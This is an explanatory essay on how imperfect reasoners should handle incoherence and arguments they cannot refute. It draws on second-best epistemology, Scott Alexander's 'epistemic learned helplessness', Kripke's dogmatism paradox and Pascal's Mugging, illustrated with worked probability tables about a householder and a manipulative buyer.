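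Getting closer to the ideal can guarantee a benefit. For the person who gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 50% chance, we can measure inaccuracy by adding the squares of the two errors.

| Chance given to rain, and to no rain | Inaccuracy if it rains | Inaccuracy if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 50% | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| 55% and 45% | 0.405 | 0.605 |
| 70% and 30% | 0.18 | 0.98 |

Moving to 55% and 45% makes the person more accurate whether or not it rains, and protects them from a bookmaker who could otherwise have taken 10 cents from them for certain. Moving to 70% and 30% also makes the probabilities add up to 100%, but leaves the person less accurate if it stays dry. Konek notes in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* that Staffel's result guarantees only that *some* move towards coherence helps.

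Staffel's scale also offers no guidance on what to do next. In one of her cases, a logic student meets an unfamiliar formula that is in fact true under every assignment. A student who is 50% confident in it is further from the ideal than one who is certain of it for no reason, but most of us would call the first student more sensible. Staffel accepts that each student is rational in a different way, and says her theory is meant for evaluating beliefs rather than guiding reasoning. Jackson finds this disappointing in a theory meant for imperfect thinkers.

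### When removing a contradiction makes things worse

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that when an economy can't meet one condition of an ideal outcome, meeting the remaining conditions may no longer be best. This is the *theory of the second best*, and several philosophers have applied it to belief.

Hoek describes a man called Joe, who knows that he has to go to Sarah's birthday party and that her birthday is on Wednesday, but hasn't put the two together. When he finds nothing in his diary for Wednesday evening, he concludes that he is free. Suppose Joe then notices the conflict, trusts the diary, and gives up his belief about the date. His beliefs are now consistent, but he has dropped a true belief and kept a false one, and he will miss the party. He would have done better to leave the conflict unresolved until he could check the invitation.

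Keeping a conflict for longer is sometimes best. Suppose a reliable surveyor tells the householder that exactly one of 100 beliefs about the house is false, but not which one. The 100 beliefs and the surveyor's report can't all be true. Giving up one belief at random restores consistency, but the other 99 and the report then imply that the abandoned belief was the false one, which will be wrong 99 times out of 100. Giving up all 100 avoids this mistake but discards 99 true beliefs. Pinto, in *Inconsistency, Rationality and Relativism*, also defends knowingly keeping an inconsistency in two kinds of case.

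These examples don't refute Staffel, because "approaching an ideal" can mean several things. Daoust (2024), in *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be*, imagines an ideal party with 100 guests and cake for 100. If nobody comes, baking for 100 copies a feature of the ideal but wastes the cake. Baking one piece per guest avoids the waste, so it can be better to preserve the ideal's proportions than its features. But preserving proportions isn't always best either. Daoust models a woman with three connected probabilities and a constraint that prevents her from satisfying one of the ideal proportions. Her best option then violates another, and her probabilities for a claim and its denial add up to about 94% instead of 100%. The constraint is artificial, so the model shows only that such cases are possible.

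Carr gives a reason why people might forbid even some inferences that can never lead from truth to falsehood. Joseph-Louis Lagrange proved that every whole number is the sum of four squares (7, for example, is 4 + 1 + 1 + 1). An ideal reasoner could infer this theorem from the axioms of arithmetic in one step, but if a person did so, we would call it a lucky guess. Carr argues that people need to rely on each other's conclusions, so they settle on a small set of steps that everyone can follow.

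### An argument with no visible flaw

Suppose a man who buys houses gives a homeowner a ten-premise argument that a brown stain means the house will collapse within a month, and offers to buy it at half price. The homeowner checks the argument and can't find a flaw. An ideal reasoner would either find one or accept the conclusion, but the homeowner needs a policy for arguments that are too hard to judge.

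DiPaolo (2019), in *Second best epistemology*, calls such rules norms of compensation, because they tell imperfect people how to make up for their imperfections. Norms of perfection describe how people would behave if they were perfect. Wolfgang Schwarz thinks the distinction is useful but would like an argument that people should compensate at all. Probability theory provides such an argument in the householder's case.

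Even if the argument is valid, the householder can reject its conclusion by doubting the premises, because validity guarantees only that the conclusion is true if all the premises are. Suppose the householder gave collapse a chance of one in 1,000 before the visit. To keep that figure, the householder's doubts about the ten premises must add up to at least 99.9 percentage points, and ten points of doubt about each is enough. The householder can therefore consistently find every premise 90% likely and the conclusion almost certainly false. Zeno of Elea argued in the fifth century BC that a runner can never finish a race, because there is always half of the remaining distance to cover first. People who couldn't find the flaw in his argument were right to go on believing that runners finish races.

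How much the argument should change the householder's belief depends on how often they find no flaw in arguments for false conclusions. In the next table, we assume that they find no flaw in 90% of arguments for true conclusions, and that the buyer would have made his case whether or not the house was in danger.

| Arguments for false conclusions in which the householder finds no flaw | Chance of collapse after hearing the argument |
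|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.15% |
| 5% | 1.8% |
| 0.1% | 47% |

If suspending judgement means treating collapse as about as likely as not, it is justified only if the householder catches all but about one in 1,000 false arguments. The householder can instead disbelieve the conclusion without deciding where the flaw is.

The first row of the table is the case for setting the argument aside. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2013) describes reading *Ages in Chaos*, Immanuel Velikovsky's rewriting of ancient history. He found the book obviously correct, then the rebuttals, then the replies to the rebuttals, and so on. He got out of this cycle by reading similar writers, who variously traced the story of Noah's Flood to the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation and giant waves from a meteor strike. All of them seemed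 to have proved their case. If four incompatible theories have equally convincing arguments, a reader can know that at least three of those arguments are wrong without finding a flaw in any of them.

Alexander decided that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, so he accepted what professors of archaeology believe. He reasons that if false arguments convince him as often as true ones, being convinced is no evidence, and he should keep his original opinion. He trusts his own judgement on most other subjects. He also writes that he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that such an argument was right, which goes further than his reasoning allows. Someone who starts with a probability of zero, rather than one in 1,000, can never learn that they were wrong.

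### Kripke's dogmatism paradox

The danger of setting arguments aside is that people can do it to any argument they dislike. In the early 1970s, the philosopher Saul Kripke raised a paradox that seems to justify this. Suppose the householder knows that the house is safe. Then any evidence that it is unsafe is misleading. The householder knows this too, and it is sensible to avoid being misled. So the householder can decide to ignore all future evidence that the house is unsafe, including the surveyor's.

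Harman, who published the paradox in 1973, answered that new evidence can destroy knowledge. Once the surveyor points out a crack in a supporting wall, the householder may no longer know that the house is safe, and so no longer has a reason to call the crack misleading. This explains why people have to take account of evidence they have already seen, but not why they should look for more. A householder who never lets the surveyor in still knows the house is safe, if they knew it before, and so still has a reason to avoid the inspection.

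Good's argument that people should use all available evidence fills this gap only for ideal reasoners, because it assumes that they will weigh the evidence correctly. It doesn't cover people whom clever talkers can easily mislead. These limited reasoners may sometimes be right not to listen, but not for the reason in the paradox. Kripke's dogmatist dismisses an argument because of its conclusion, whereas Alexander dismisses it because he can't tell good arguments of that kind from bad ones. Alexander's reason applies equally to arguments for what he already believes, so anyone who uses it against Velikovsky but still finds the rebuttals convincing on their merits is applying it inconsistently.

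The policy protects people's existing errors even when they use it consistently. Alexander notes that in some circles the claim that astrology *doesn't* work sounds strange, so people there would use the same policy to reject the truth. The harm also accumulates when people dismiss arguments one at a time. In the second row of the table, one argument raises the chance of collapse only from 0.1% to 0.15%, but twenty independent arguments of that strength would raise it to 77%. A householder who ignored each one because it made so little difference would end up badly wrong.

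Alexander concedes that people without this defence are more likely to fall for bad theories, but thinks they are the only ones who can discover that something basic is wrong. A community may therefore do better if its members don't all follow the same policy. Daoust describes a model by the philosopher Philip Kitcher in which researchers divide their efforts between rival approaches. Suppose ten researchers would have a 60% chance of solving a problem if they all used the favoured approach. If they split evenly, the five using the favoured approach have a 50% chance and the five using its rival have an independent 40% chance. The chance that at least one group succeeds is then 70%, so the community benefits from the split even though the group using the rival approach will probably fail.

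### Safeguards

One safeguard is to ask how often arguments of the same type have turned out to be right. Without refuting the buyer's argument, the householder can notice that it ends with an urgent sale to the buyer, as many dishonest arguments do. The weakness of this test is that every argument belongs to many types. Alfred Wegener, a meteorologist, argued in 1912 that the continents move. Theories by outsiders that most experts reject have a poor record, but geologists accepted this one after about half a century.

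The reliability of the source matters for the same reason. The table is based on the assumption that the buyer would have made his argument even if the house was safe. An engineer with no stake in the sale would be much less likely to argue that way about a safe house, so the same ten premises would deserve more weight coming from the engineer. A complexity theorist could ignore a stranger's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but not one that came with a computer-checked proof. Judging sources is harder in what the philosopher Neil Levy calls polluted epistemic environments. Tomat's *Linking the Normative and the Descriptive* describes these as places where much of the information is false and people imitate the signs of expertise. Suspending judgement may then be the best a layperson can do.

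The stakes affect how much checking is worthwhile. Suppose a collapse would cost the householder $400,000, and a $500 survey would reveal the danger in time to prevent it. If the chance of collapse is 0.1%, the survey is worth $400 and the householder should skip it. If the chance is 0.15%, the survey is worth $600 and the householder should pay for it, while remaining almost sure the house is safe. Selling at half price would make no sense in either case. An argument can therefore justify a check without justifying belief in its conclusion or the action it recommends.

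But people who invent an argument can also invent the stakes. In Pascal's Mugging, a thought experiment, a stranger asks for money and promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of getting it seems to justify paying. Alexander says he has never heard a coherent argument against this or met anyone who fully accepts it. The householder can estimate how bad a collapse would be without relying on the buyer, but the mugger's victim has only the mugger's word for the reward.

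The remaining safeguard is to be ready to reopen the question. This is easier if the reasoner decides in advance what would justify doing so, because a person who waits to see the new evidence can usually find an excuse to dismiss it. The householder could write down the buyer's argument, note any others that point the same way, and list some signs that a sinking house would explain and a leaking bath would not. If the upstairs doors begin to stick, the householder should go through the ten premises again or call an engineer who can check them.
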